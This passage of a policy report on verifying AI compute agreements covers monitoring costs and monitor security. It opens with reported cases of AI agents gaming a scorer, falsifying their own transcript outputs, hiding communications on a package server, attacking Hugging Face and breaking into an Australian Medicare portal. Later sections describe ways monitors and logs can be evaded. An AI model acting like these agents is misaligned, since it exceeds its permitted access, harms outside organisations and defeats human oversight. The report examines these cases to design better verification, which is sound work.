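OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine its records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Greenblatt was on contract from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

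The researchers had two main sources. The first was a copy of the relevant part of Artifactory, a server that supplied the agents with software packages and that they had turned into an improvised message board. The copy contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with the letters the agents used to mark their messages. Many of these were fragments of files. After reassembling them, the researchers counted more than 70,000 messages and files. The second source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

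Wijk and colleagues found from these records that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face refers to a single "agent" throughout the timeline that Schneier quotes.

The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face had inferred that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible. Server logs would look much the same under either explanation, and only the record of the agents' reasoning could distinguish them.

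### Gaps and false entries in the transcripts

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each agent's run but not for each action. Wijk and colleagues had to estimate when each action happened, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts also had small gaps. When an agent's container (the isolated environment in which it worked) reset, the transcript lost the most recent activity.

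To measure what their set of transcripts was missing, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the set included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and a little over 90% of the activity itself. A verifier could test a compute ledger in a similar way, by drawing events at random from network or power records and looking for the matching ledger entries. The method works only if the record being sampled is complete. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, a day after agents gained administrator control of the system that hosted it. The researchers saw agents try to delete messages and fail, but could not rule out that some attempts had succeeded.

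At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false results. In one test, an agent ran a command that should have returned the word "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" instead. The agents had found a way to display one command while running another. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating.

OpenAI's own report states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that agents altered outputs in the transcripts. Part of the explanation may be that the transcripts still showed the agents setting up the tampering, so a careful reader could discover it. But the commands and outputs recorded after that point could be false, as the readings at Natanz were. All the examples the researchers found were small and obvious, and they acknowledge that more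 skillful tampering would have been harder to detect.

### Who chose the records and who read them

Wijk and colleagues could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied a broader one containing every transcript from that week's test that mentioned the message board, and the researchers substantially revised their findings. They praise OpenAI's cooperation, and also disclose that while drafting and editing they were aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. An inspector facing a hostile operator would need the right to choose the records.

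Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read in six days. AI agents did most of the reading and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. They made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, their summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively.

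Another problem was that the researchers did the analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They say the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

### The warnings before July

OpenAI's records contained signs of trouble long before the break-in.

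| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Incident response leaders still did not appreciate the board's significance in early July |
| June 27 | An alert about a program scanning the internal network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to stop |
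| July 5 | An alert after Artifactory failed | Staff found that agents had taken control of it, rebuilt it and blocked the known flaws; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual account activity | Staff stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

In June, two weeks before the first intrusion at Hugging Face, the responders knew that agents were using Artifactory to pass messages and reach other parts of the network, and they knew which test the agents came from. They did not judge this serious enough to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

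The decision in June is easier to understand in the context of ExploitGym, which tests agents on attacking software and where some activity that looks like an attack is therefore normal. An alert is more informative when permitted work looks nothing like forbidden work, and a verifier trying to distinguish permitted from forbidden training would often lack that advantage.

OpenAI has since expanded a system in which AI monitors read agents' reasoning and actions. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that assessment after studying the incident and gives no false alarm rate. After the attack, which ran from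 a Saturday to a Monday, Hugging Face changed its procedures so that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had records of another breach for almost two months before it documented what had happened. An internal agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from nearly 100 pages of government emails and messages:

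1. On June 19, between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time, the agent entered the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.
2. By August 12, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach. It came to light in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
3. At 2:42 a.m. on September 10, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public.
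4. At 2:12 p.m. on September 11, the agency's staff saw the email during a daily check of the inbox.
5. On September 15, they confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.

The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized OpenAI's delay and that an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

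OpenAI's logs were detailed enough to show that its agent had read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or set up lasting access. Australia first learned about the break-in to its server from OpenAI's email, which an operator with something to hide would have had no reason to send.

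### The delay between recording and reading

In most of these cases, some of the evidence existed well before anyone understood it.

| Case | Evidence that already existed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's workshops | Camera recordings from February 2021 | The IAEA never received them |
| Stuxnet | A copy submitted to a malware scanner in 2007 | More than five years |
| Triton | The shutdown in June 2017 | About two months |
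| Hugging Face's own systems | Telemetry from July 11 | No more than a few days |
| OpenAI's research systems | The alert of June 27 | 23 days until OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal | The agent's records from June 19 | Up to 54 days, then another 29 before OpenAI told Australia |

The causes differed, and so would the remedies. The IAEA needed access. At the Saudi plant and in OpenAI's response to the June alert, people examined the evidence in time but misjudged it, and more logging might not have prevented that. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it went back through old runs, and the warning then sat in an inbox for another day and a half. Hugging Face was the fastest, and it analyzed its telemetry automatically as the data arrived.

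How much a delay matters depends on what the verifier wants to do. A log that inspectors read after two months may be enough to punish a violation, provided it still exists and is genuine. But two months is too late to stop a training run that lasts a month, because by then the operator has the finished model and may have copied it elsewhere.

The delays in the table probably understate the problem, because the table omits breaches that companies have logged but not yet discovered.

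## What logging and monitoring cost

Logging and monitoring require equipment to make the records, storage to hold them, and staff and computers to read them soon enough to act on them. Monitoring may also slow the chips, and some of the parts it needs do not exist yet and will take years to develop. Nobody has built a complete monitoring system for an AI data center, so nobody has measured the total cost. The published figures are mostly targets and estimates, and the few measurements come mainly from other fields.

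### Equipment

Cankaya wants the equipment that operators add to existing data centers to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These targets reflect a judgment about what governments and companies would accept, and Cankaya adds that paying far more would be sensible if it prevented a catastrophe.

If each accelerator costs $40,000, including its share of the server, a site with 100,000 of them has $4 billion of hardware. The 1% target then allows $40 million, or $400 per accelerator. A pod of 300 accelerators would get $120,000 for its network tap, active warden, shielding and share of the isolated room for reruns. At 10%, it would get $1.2 million. Some of these parts are not yet on the market, so it is hard to judge whether either sum is enough.

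Sensors may be cheaper. If a current probe like the ones tested on the H200 cost $200 with its electronics, putting one on every GPU would cost $20 million, or 0.5% of the cost of the hardware. A single power meter for the whole building would cost far less but would miss more.

For logs built into the chip, the closest measure of overhead is the space they take up. According to figures Ansari reports, Petrie's scattered security blocks would use at most 0.5% of an H100's transistors. This estimate is for an unbuilt design and excludes the cost of developing and testing the blocks.

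### Storage

Storage is the easiest cost to calculate. The illustrative figures below are for the same site with 100,000 accelerators, at an assumed 16 bytes per reading and $50 per terabyte (TB) for disks and the servers that hold them. A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 terabytes.

| Record | Assumption | Volume | Storage cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant readings | 10,000 readings a second | 5 TB a year | $250 a year |
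| Accelerator telemetry | 50 readings a second per chip | 7 TB a day | $350 a day |
| Users' requests and answers | 2,000 tokens a second per chip, 4 bytes each | 69 TB a day | $3,500 a day |
| One full copy of the chips' memory | 80 gigabytes per chip | 8 PB | $400,000 |
| All network traffic | 400 gigabits a second per chip | 5 PB a second | $250,000 a second |

A year of plant readings fits on one hard disk, so cost is not a good reason to delete them. By contrast, storing all the network traffic from four and a half hours would cost as much as the accelerators.

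This is why the designs rely on hashes and samples. At Shavit's rate of one snapshot per chip every ten days, 100,000 chips produce 10,000 snapshots a day. At 32 bytes per hash, the verifier receives 320 kilobytes a day. The operator still has to store the weights behind the hashes, which could take up to 800 terabytes a day if they filled every chip's memory. However, many chips hold identical portions, which the operator needs to store only once.

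Even storing only hashes of the traffic between accelerators would be impractical. At one hash per megabyte, 5 petabytes of traffic a second would produce about 14 petabytes of hashes a day. Cankaya's plan for inference avoids this by keeping the heaviest traffic inside the pod, where it never crosses a tap. Instead of storing the tapped traffic, the operator can also recreate it when the verifier asks for it, provided the copy matches the original exactly.

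Sensors can also produce a lot of data. At two bytes per measurement, 100,000 current probes like Gargiulo and Kulp's would produce 173 petabytes a day at the full sampling rate, or about 0.7 petabytes at the lowest rate they tried. A small computer next to each probe could reduce this further by scoring each five-second recording of current and then discarding it. At 16 bytes per score, the scores would total 28 gigabytes a day, but nobody could re-examine the recordings after learning of a new disguise.

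### A logging rule that most US agencies missed

The US government has already tried to make federal agencies keep far more logs. After the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders reached agencies through a software update, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-21-31 in August 2021. It gave agencies two years to reach the highest required logging level. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that only three of 23 agencies had done so by August 2023. Another 17 had not reached even the basic level, partly because agencies had to meet every requirement to qualify, and one of them had met 98%.

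One official told GAO that their agency collected just over 7 terabytes of logs a day and estimated that it would need to collect 70 to comply. At $50 per terabyte, storing a year of logs at the higher rate would cost about $1.3 million, which is not much for a federal agency, so storage alone probably does not explain the difficulty. Officials also needed money for staff, software licenses and analysis tools, and 12 agencies had technical problems such as old systems. One agency expected to triple the team responsible. Another estimated that the work would take more than nine years without extra money for contractors.

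In May 2026, OMB withdrew the rule. OMB's director wrote in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) that keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Agencies also needed advanced AI tools to make sense of the data, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026).

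The new rule requires agencies to log a minimum set of events and lets them choose what else to log according to risk. Agencies must keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The rule covers industrial controllers as well as ordinary computers, and Vought ordered the cybersecurity agency CISA to explain how to monitor equipment that cannot keep its own logs. CyberScoop reports that one analyst questioned how much harm the government might do by dropping the old rule before the new one was fully in place.

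A verifier who asked data centers to keep everything would probably face the same problem with even more data. It would be cheaper to decide first which claims the records have to support. To check a ban on large training runs, for example, a verifier might keep job records and power readings for years but delete most temperature readings after a month. A later investigation might need the deleted data, however.

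### Slower computation

A slowdown can cost more than the monitoring equipment that causes it. If monitoring slowed the 100,000 accelerators by 5%, the operator would lose the equivalent of 5,000 accelerators, which would cost $200 million at the price above. That is five times the budget under Cankaya's 1% target.

Some methods barely affect speed. Rahman and Tajdari read counters that the GPU already keeps, and an optical splitter copies a signal without delaying it. The slowdown from a guarantee processor that handles all of an accelerator's traffic is still unknown.

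On-chip snapshots add little overhead on a single chip, but the chips in a training run wait for one another, so a pause on one may hold up all of them. A billion weights take up about 2 gigabytes, which an H100 can send out in roughly 0.03 seconds. With 10,000 snapshots a day, the pauses would total about five minutes, or 0.4% of the day. If each snapshot had to cover all 80 gigabytes of memory, the pauses would total three and a half hours. The firmware could avoid most of this delay by copying the weights to a spare part of the chip's memory and sending them out while training continues.

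The computing needed for reruns depends on how much work the verifier checks. In Cankaya's plan, three separate clusters repeat every sample, so checking 1% of the work takes about 3% as much computing as the original. If the operator sets aside 1% of its computing for reruns, the verifier can check one request in 300. FlashProve's proofs took 72 times as long as the original work, so the same budget would cover one request in 7,200 with proofs like these. These figures are rough because checking an existing answer can be faster than generating it.

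### People and false alarms

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has estimated the paperwork cost of CIP-015-1, a rule on monitoring traffic inside grid companies' control networks. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2025), about 400 companies will each spend 340 hours a year for the first three years documenting their procedures, at about $85 an hour. This comes to 136,000 hours and $11.6 million a year. The notice lists a cost of $32,116 per company, but dividing its total by 400 gives about $29,000. The full cost will be higher because the estimate leaves out the monitoring equipment and the analysts who respond to alerts.

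For AI, the number of analysts would depend heavily on false alarms. Cankaya expects a verification system to screen millions of workloads a day. If software checks one million a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it produces 1,000 false alerts a day. Clearing those at half an hour each would take 500 hours, enough to keep more than 60 people busy every day of the year, and would cost about $15.5 million a year at FERC's hourly rate. At the same half hour per alarm, the 27,000 daily alarms calculated earlier for Kimpson's current monitor on 10,000 GPUs would occupy nearly 1,700 people.

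False alerts also make real ones easier to miss. If one of the million workloads breaks the rules and the software catches it, its alert is one of 1,001. Analysts who have already dismissed hundreds that day may dismiss it too, a problem known as alert fatigue. Trade associations raised alert fatigue as an objection when FERC proposed extending CIP-015 to more systems. FERC replied that companies could learn what normal traffic looks like and set their alert thresholds accordingly. But raising the threshold usually means missing more real violations.

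A verifier could instead check 3,000 random workloads a day, few enough for one person to handle the false alerts. As in Cankaya's plan, a sample of this size would probably expose an operator who broke the rules in 0.1% of workloads. But sampling is a poor way to find a single forbidden workload, because the sample would have only a 0.3% chance of including that one out of the million.

Another option is to run a second automatic test on each alert. If it cleared 99% of the false ones, analysts would have ten a day left to examine. The two tests need to fail for different reasons, since otherwise an unusual but permitted job might trigger a false alert in both.

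False alarms between states have consequences beyond salary costs. Cankaya warns that an agreement will quickly collapse if the verifier treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation. Each unresolved alert might require a meeting of officials or an inspection.

Nuclear inspections give an idea of what a permanent international staff costs. IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, or 39% of the agency's operational regular budget. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. At the 2024 number of activities, the 2026 budget comes to about €57,000 per activity, though it also pays for cameras, laboratories and analysis at headquarters.

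The same budget comes to roughly €600,000 for each of the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. At that rate, the 232 inspectors in Shavit's example would cost about €140 million a year. The comparison is crude, because the figures come from different years and inspecting a chip is different from weighing uranium. But it suggests that a worldwide inspection agency would cost much less than the hardware it inspected, since €140 million would buy only about 4,000 accelerators at $40,000 each.

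### Development time

Secure logging built into the chip would take the longest. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop it. Getting enough of the new chips into use would take another 4 years. If development began at the end of 2026, both steps would be complete between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Ansari adds that these rules are practical only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and that this period may last about as long as the development work. If a government waited for clear evidence of danger before funding the work, new manufacturers might appear in the meantime.

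Cankaya requires the design to be quick enough to install that existing sites can be equipped within weeks or months, but no one has yet tested this in an installation. US agencies had two years to improve ordinary logging, and most failed. However, they had many kinds of old equipment, while a large AI data center has thousands of nearly identical servers. A working installation could be copied quickly from one pod to the next, but the first one still has to pass tests by both sides.

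Two proposals from 2026 call for faster development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on July 28 to support tools for controlling the pace of AI development. It calls for an effort as ambitious as Project Vela, which developed ways to detect nuclear tests from a distance, and the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. Amodo does not say what this would cost, and it would benefit from the spending because it builds verification hardware.

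In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also recommend speeding up the development of verification technology. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, are uncertain whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm. They therefore looked for policies that have small downsides or clear benefits even if AI never automates its own research and the feared risks do not appear. Research on verification plausibly meets this test, because a prototype gives governments an option without committing them to an agreement. Installing the technology in every data center in advance would be much harder to justify this way.

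### Who would pay

Under a national law, the operator would probably pay for its own monitoring and pass some of the cost on to customers. CIP-015 similarly makes grid companies responsible for the work. The federal government set a deadline for agencies to meet its logging rule without providing enough money, and officials at 17 agencies told GAO that funding or limited resources had hindered their compliance.

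A treaty would also need a shared budget. The IAEA's members pay annual dues, and for 2026 they agreed to keep the regular budget at the previous year's level despite rising prices and more work. Over two years, this leaves the agency with €51 million less than it had proposed. In a statement on the agency's 2025 accounts, the EU said €124.2 million of that year's dues, nearly a third, was still unpaid. In a statement on the 2027 budget, the EU said safeguards would likely need more money as the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities grow.

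An AI inspection agency that depended on dues could have the same problem, and a state that disliked its findings could pay late. A fee on each registered chip might provide steadier income. With 10 million accelerators registered, a fee of about €17 per chip per year would raise as much as the IAEA spends annually on verification. The agency could also compare each operator's payments with the chip registry.

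### The burden on small operators

Many of these costs do not shrink with the size of the site. An operator needs a secure room, guards and someone to answer the verifier's questions whether it has 1,000 accelerators or 100,000. If these fixed costs came to $2 million a year, they would equal 0.05% of the hardware's price at the larger site and 5% at the smaller one. Some small companies might close or sell to a larger competitor. Fist and colleagues list the concentration of power in a few companies among the harms that AI regulation should avoid.

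Monitoring rules usually limit the burden on small operators by exempting them. FERC's security rules apply to about 1,636 US companies, but FERC expected CIP-015-1 to add paperwork for only 400 of them, very few of them small, because the rule covers only the more important control systems, which small companies rarely own. Exempting small AI sites would leave a larger gap, since a site with 1,000 H100s running at full speed could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 116 days, and several exempt sites could work together. Small sites could instead send the verifier their cloud bills and power readings, which cost little to collect, and face a full inspection only if the two did not match.

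Size may also matter less than the complexity and age of the equipment. Two of the three agencies that met the federal logging deadline, the Small Business Administration (SBA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), are much smaller than most of the departments that missed it. The SBA had started simplifying its security services before the rule came out, and the NSF worked closely with its monitoring software supplier. Three agencies are too few to prove this, but a small AI company with one type of server might find logging easier than a large company with several generations of chips.

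Suppliers could spread the cost by building logging into what they sell. Federal News Network reports that CISA and Microsoft tested free advanced logging with a few agencies in 2024 and later extended it to all federal agencies. A cloud company could similarly install taps and meters once for all the tenants of a building. A small AI developer would then pay only a share, but it would depend on the cloud company, which may also be a competitor, for the records that prove its compliance.

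## Security and confidentiality of the monitoring systems

The operator of a monitored data center may want the monitoring equipment to report ordinary customer traffic while the site trains a forbidden model. The overseer may want the equipment to send out more than the agreement allows, such as a model's weights or a valuable training method. Criminals or a third country's intelligence service may want to break into the site through the equipment. Protection against one of these parties can help another. For example, if the overseer can update a monitor's software remotely, it can quickly repair a flaw that the operator might exploit. But the overseer, or an intruder who broke into its network, could also use remote updates to install a program that copies secrets.

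### Operator, overseer and outsider

Cankaya assumes that both the operator and the verifier may cheat, and that each may be a government colluding with all its domestic companies. An operator gains little by switching a monitor off, because the verifier would notice the missing hashes. To cheat undetected, it has to make the monitor produce plausible false hashes that also pass later checks. A verifier who secretly controls a network tap still has to get the stolen data out of the building, and the operator receives a copy of everything the tap sends. The verifier might therefore try to recruit inspectors or guards. Cankaya suggests that the operator could insist on inspection teams whose members have diverse backgrounds and watch one another.

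The verifier can tolerate much more leakage than the operator can. A hidden signal of one kilobit a second would be far too slow for moving a large model past the tap. But even a few bits leaked from the isolated room where the verifier's computers rerun samples could matter to the operator. A verifier who leaked one bit per check, by choosing whether it failed, would need 256 checks to steal a 256-bit encryption key. About half of those checks would fail, so the agreed limit on faults should stop the theft early. Leaking the answer to a single yes-or-no question, however, would take only one check.

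Many sites are poorly protected against outsiders even before anyone adds a monitor. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an assessment that existing data centers and AI companies could not prevent a capable state from stealing model weights. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from a US think tank, notes that Chinese state-sponsored groups have stayed undetected in critical US networks for months or even years. It also argues that building in security from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, which is a drawback for Cankaya's plan to add monitors to existing sites. Official guidance is recent. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which looks for threats and security gaps at these sites, came out as a draft in July.

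### Deterring a cheater who fears exposure

No monitor can withstand every attack by a state, but it may not have to if the state wants to avoid getting caught. This argument comes from cryptography, where Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, studied how parties who distrust each other can compute a joint result without revealing their private data. Earlier methods assumed either that everyone would follow the rules, which gave weak protection, or that a cheater would cheat in any way possible, which made the methods too slow for practical use. They proposed a middle case, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but not to get caught. They think this describes many business, political and diplomatic settings.

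A method has a deterrence factor of ε, a number between 0 and 1, if it catches any attempt to cheat with a probability of at least ε. The attempt may still succeed. In the basic method, one party prepares two scrambled copies of the calculation, and the other opens one at random to check it. If one copy is rigged, the cheater has a 50% chance of getting caught, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, nine of which are opened, ε rises to 9/10.

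Cankaya argues that a treaty deters cheating when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the gain. A covert attacker has to stay hidden on every attempt, whereas an openly hostile one can try again after each failure. If each attempt has a 50% chance of detection, the chance that ten independent attempts all escape detection is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. This favors the defender, who can combine several imperfect layers of monitoring.

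The argument has limits. Cankaya points out that a state can practice in secret on a replica of the monitoring system and then use only the attacks that worked reliably. The penalty also has to come soon enough to matter, and it may not deter a state that expects a decisive lead from one secret training run. A reader of Cankaya's draft raised another case, in which the AI model itself cheats. A model with harmful aims could act through permitted channels, so the hashes would match, and it might not care about being caught later. Cankaya's threat model includes only human adversaries.

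### Telling a fault from a violation

Aumann and Lindell also require that a method accuse a party only if that party cheated. A mathematical protocol can guarantee this, but monitoring a data center cannot, because a mismatched hash might come from a random memory error in a chip. An operator who cheats can therefore blame a hardware fault, which reduces the expected penalty for cheating.

Suppose a secret run is worth 10 to the operator, and the operator would lose 30 if the other side ended the agreement because of it.

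| Chance of detection | Chance that the other side concludes it was cheating | Expected loss | Is cheating deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 15 | Yes |
| 90% | 100% | 27 | Yes |
| 90% | 30% | 8.1 | No |

In this example, a monitor that gives indisputable evidence of half of all violations is a better deterrent than one that detects 90% of them but leaves the violator a believable excuse.

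Another reader of the draft described how an operator could exploit this by keeping its violations rare enough to blend in with the false alarms, until the verifier got used to dismissing them. The reader argued that diplomacy cannot solve this, because the detector's false-alarm rate limits how certain any investigation can be. Cankaya wants tests before deployment to establish which false alarms are typical and what causes them, and expects the operator to disclose more at each step of an investigation.

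*Calling Out Cheaters* describes a cryptographic protocol in which a party that detects cheating also receives a certificate of it. The certificate can convince an outsider, such as a judge, and nobody can forge one to frame an innocent party. Signed hashes could similarly prove to other governments that an operator's stored records do not match what its network carried, but not that the mismatch was deliberate.

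### Weaknesses found in real equipment

In 2020, intruders altered an update to Orion, a SolarWinds program that many organizations used to monitor their networks. As many as 18,000 customers received the update. The US government later said that the intruders had then compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, and it blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. The update carried a valid SolarWinds signature and circulated for about nine months before the security company FireEye discovered the intrusion. A valid signature identifies who released a program but doesn't guarantee that the program is safe. Attestation has the same limit, since it would have correctly confirmed that a machine with the altered update was running the official version.

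The management controller, a small computer inside each server, has also had serious flaws. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed one that could give an intruder full control of the device. The flaw was in MegaRAC, software that many server makers install on these controllers, so servers from different brands can share the same weakness. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers were known to have used, the first in this kind of controller to be listed. Sites such as the Marconi100 supercomputer take their power readings from these controllers, so an intruder could falsify the readings without touching the software that runs the computing jobs.

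In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on trusted execution environments, the protected areas of a processor that are supposed to keep data safe even from the machine's owner. The attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, affected server processors from Intel, AMD or both, and the equipment cost about $1,000 or less. Two of the attacks obtained keys that Intel processors use for attestation, which let the researchers sign false statements about what a machine was running. TEE.fail also showed that AI work could appear to be protected by NVIDIA's security features when it was not.

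All three attacks required physical access to the server. Intel and AMD replied that their designs do not aim to withstand such attacks. That is reasonable for cloud customers who trust the data center's staff, but under a treaty, the suspected cheater owns the data center and so has physical access to the server. Ansari also lists earlier flaws, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt, in Intel's SGX, one of the best-known designs of this type.

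Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that in 2026 the Israeli security company Lava identified 32 of these chips, which the US bars from export to China. Lava found them through DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA tool that data centers use to monitor server health. The tool is meant for internal use, but outsiders can often reach it, sometimes without a password. Lava could identify the chips but not their physical location. NVIDIA did not deny the finding and called smuggling "a drop in the bucket". An export control agency would welcome such a leak, but the same weakness could show a competitor or a thief what hardware a company owns.

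### Chained hashes and write-once storage

A hash handed over at the time can expose a later change to a single record. To protect a whole log, the logging software can include each hash in the next one:

hash 1 = H(entry 1)
hash 2 = H(hash 1, entry 2)
hash 3 = H(hash 2, entry 3)

Here H is the hash function. If the operator later edits or deletes entry 1, all three hashes change, so a verifier who holds only hash 3 can detect it. If the verifier holds none of them, the operator can rewrite the log and calculate a new chain undetected. The operator can therefore freely rewrite anything logged since it last handed the verifier a hash. With hourly handovers, an operator could erase a login from the past half hour undetected, but not a month of training.

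To check one entry against a later hash in a simple chain, the verifier has to recalculate every hash in between. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing those hashes in pairs, until only one hash is left. Checking one entry out of a million then takes about 20 hashes. Cankaya suggests that network taps could sign summaries of this kind, so that the operator cannot silently drop hashes on their way to the verifier.

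Write-once storage blocks changes to a record, or its deletion, before a set date. US securities rules long required brokers to keep electronic records this way, and since 2022 have also allowed systems that keep a complete trail of changes. Write-once storage helps against intruders who want to erase their traces and operators who want to alter or remove an honest entry. But someone can still remove or destroy the disk, and an administrator may be able to change the storage settings. It also makes it hard to delete personal data that should never have been logged. Neither method helps if an entry was false from the start, like the normal readings that Stuxnet displayed at Natanz.

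### Data diodes and RAND's secure data center

A data diode lets data flow in only one direction. In a common design, an optical fiber has a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, so nothing can travel back. A cooling plant can send its readings through a diode to an outside server, and nobody can use that link to send a command to a pump. The sender also receives no confirmation that data arrived, so losses may go unnoticed unless the system numbers the messages to reveal gaps or sends them more than once to make up for losses.

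Because a diode does not filter the data it lets through, an outgoing link can still carry secrets and an incoming one can carry a malicious file. Cankaya therefore adds an operator-controlled gateway for outgoing messages. The gateway converts the optical signal to an electrical one and back, which removes any message hidden in the light itself. It also sends the data at random times to remove any message hidden in the timing. The verifier's device receives a copy of the gateway's output, so it can confirm that the operator has not altered the message.

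RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a complete facility meant to protect finished AI models from the most advanced state attackers. The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts and uses diodes to control the direction of data between them. The protocols for exchanging data between the parts would be mathematically proven to work as specified.

RAND considers such a data center possible with proven technology, but recommends detailed design work and prototypes first. Its limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access would make it impractical for most businesses, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design is meant to keep a model safe, not to convince a foreign government that the model's owner is following a treaty, so an agreement would still need monitors that the other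 side trusts.

### Duplicate monitors and simple circuits

Two monitors from separate suppliers can measure the same thing and compare results. If an attacker has a 1% chance of secretly controlling each one, and the chances are independent, the chance of controlling both is 0.01%. If both contain the same flawed component, the chance of controlling both remains 1%. The MegaRAC flaw shows that different brand names do not guarantee independence.

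Engineers already use duplicate computers in aircraft and spacecraft, though usually to protect against accidents rather than sabotage. Cankaya describes a research design called SAFER PATH, which would divide work among different processors in case one contained a hidden flaw. Its prototype used 30 identical processing cores on a single chip, so it tested the division of work but not the benefit of using different suppliers. Duplicates also add false alarms, because either device can fail. When two monitors disagree, the mismatch does not show which one is wrong, and nobody has yet settled how to report the disagreement so that neither state could block or forge the report.

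A simpler device gives an attacker less to exploit. In a research design called TrustGuard, a small checking device repeats parts of a larger processor's work before letting any results out. A prototype needed only 3,543 lines of code to describe its circuits, which Cankaya considers small enough for engineers to prove mathematically that the design is correct. Such a proof would not show whether a factory had secretly altered the chip.

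Fixed circuits are also difficult to repair. Ansari notes that if researchers break an encryption method built into hardware, the owner has to replace the hardware. A simple device also cannot interpret the data, so other computers have to, and these are more complex and easier to attack. In Cankaya's plan, these are the computers in the isolated room.

### Why the standard is tamper-evident

The remaining protection comes from seals and from inspectors who compare a device with its approved design. Cankaya wants optical parts to be replaceable without shutting the system down, so that either side can demand one for laboratory tests at very short notice.

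Security seals are weaker than they look. In 1997, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that it could defeat all 94 kinds it studied, using quick, cheap and simple methods. A seal also works only if someone checks it carefully and often. If inspectors come once a year, a broken seal could mean that the monitor's readings have been unreliable for up to 12 months.

A tamper-proof monitor would have to withstand every method of attack, including ones its designers have never heard of, and no test can show that it would. Ansari argues for a lower standard, tamper-evident assurance like that used in nuclear inspections, and bases the argument on three kinds of attacker.

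| Attacker | Likely attack | What the protection has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Company avoiding fees or reports | Mostly software | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| Well-funded group that is not a state | Selected physical attacks | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| State with specialized laboratories | Editing or probing individual chips, or sabotage during manufacture | Leave traces that inspectors can find |

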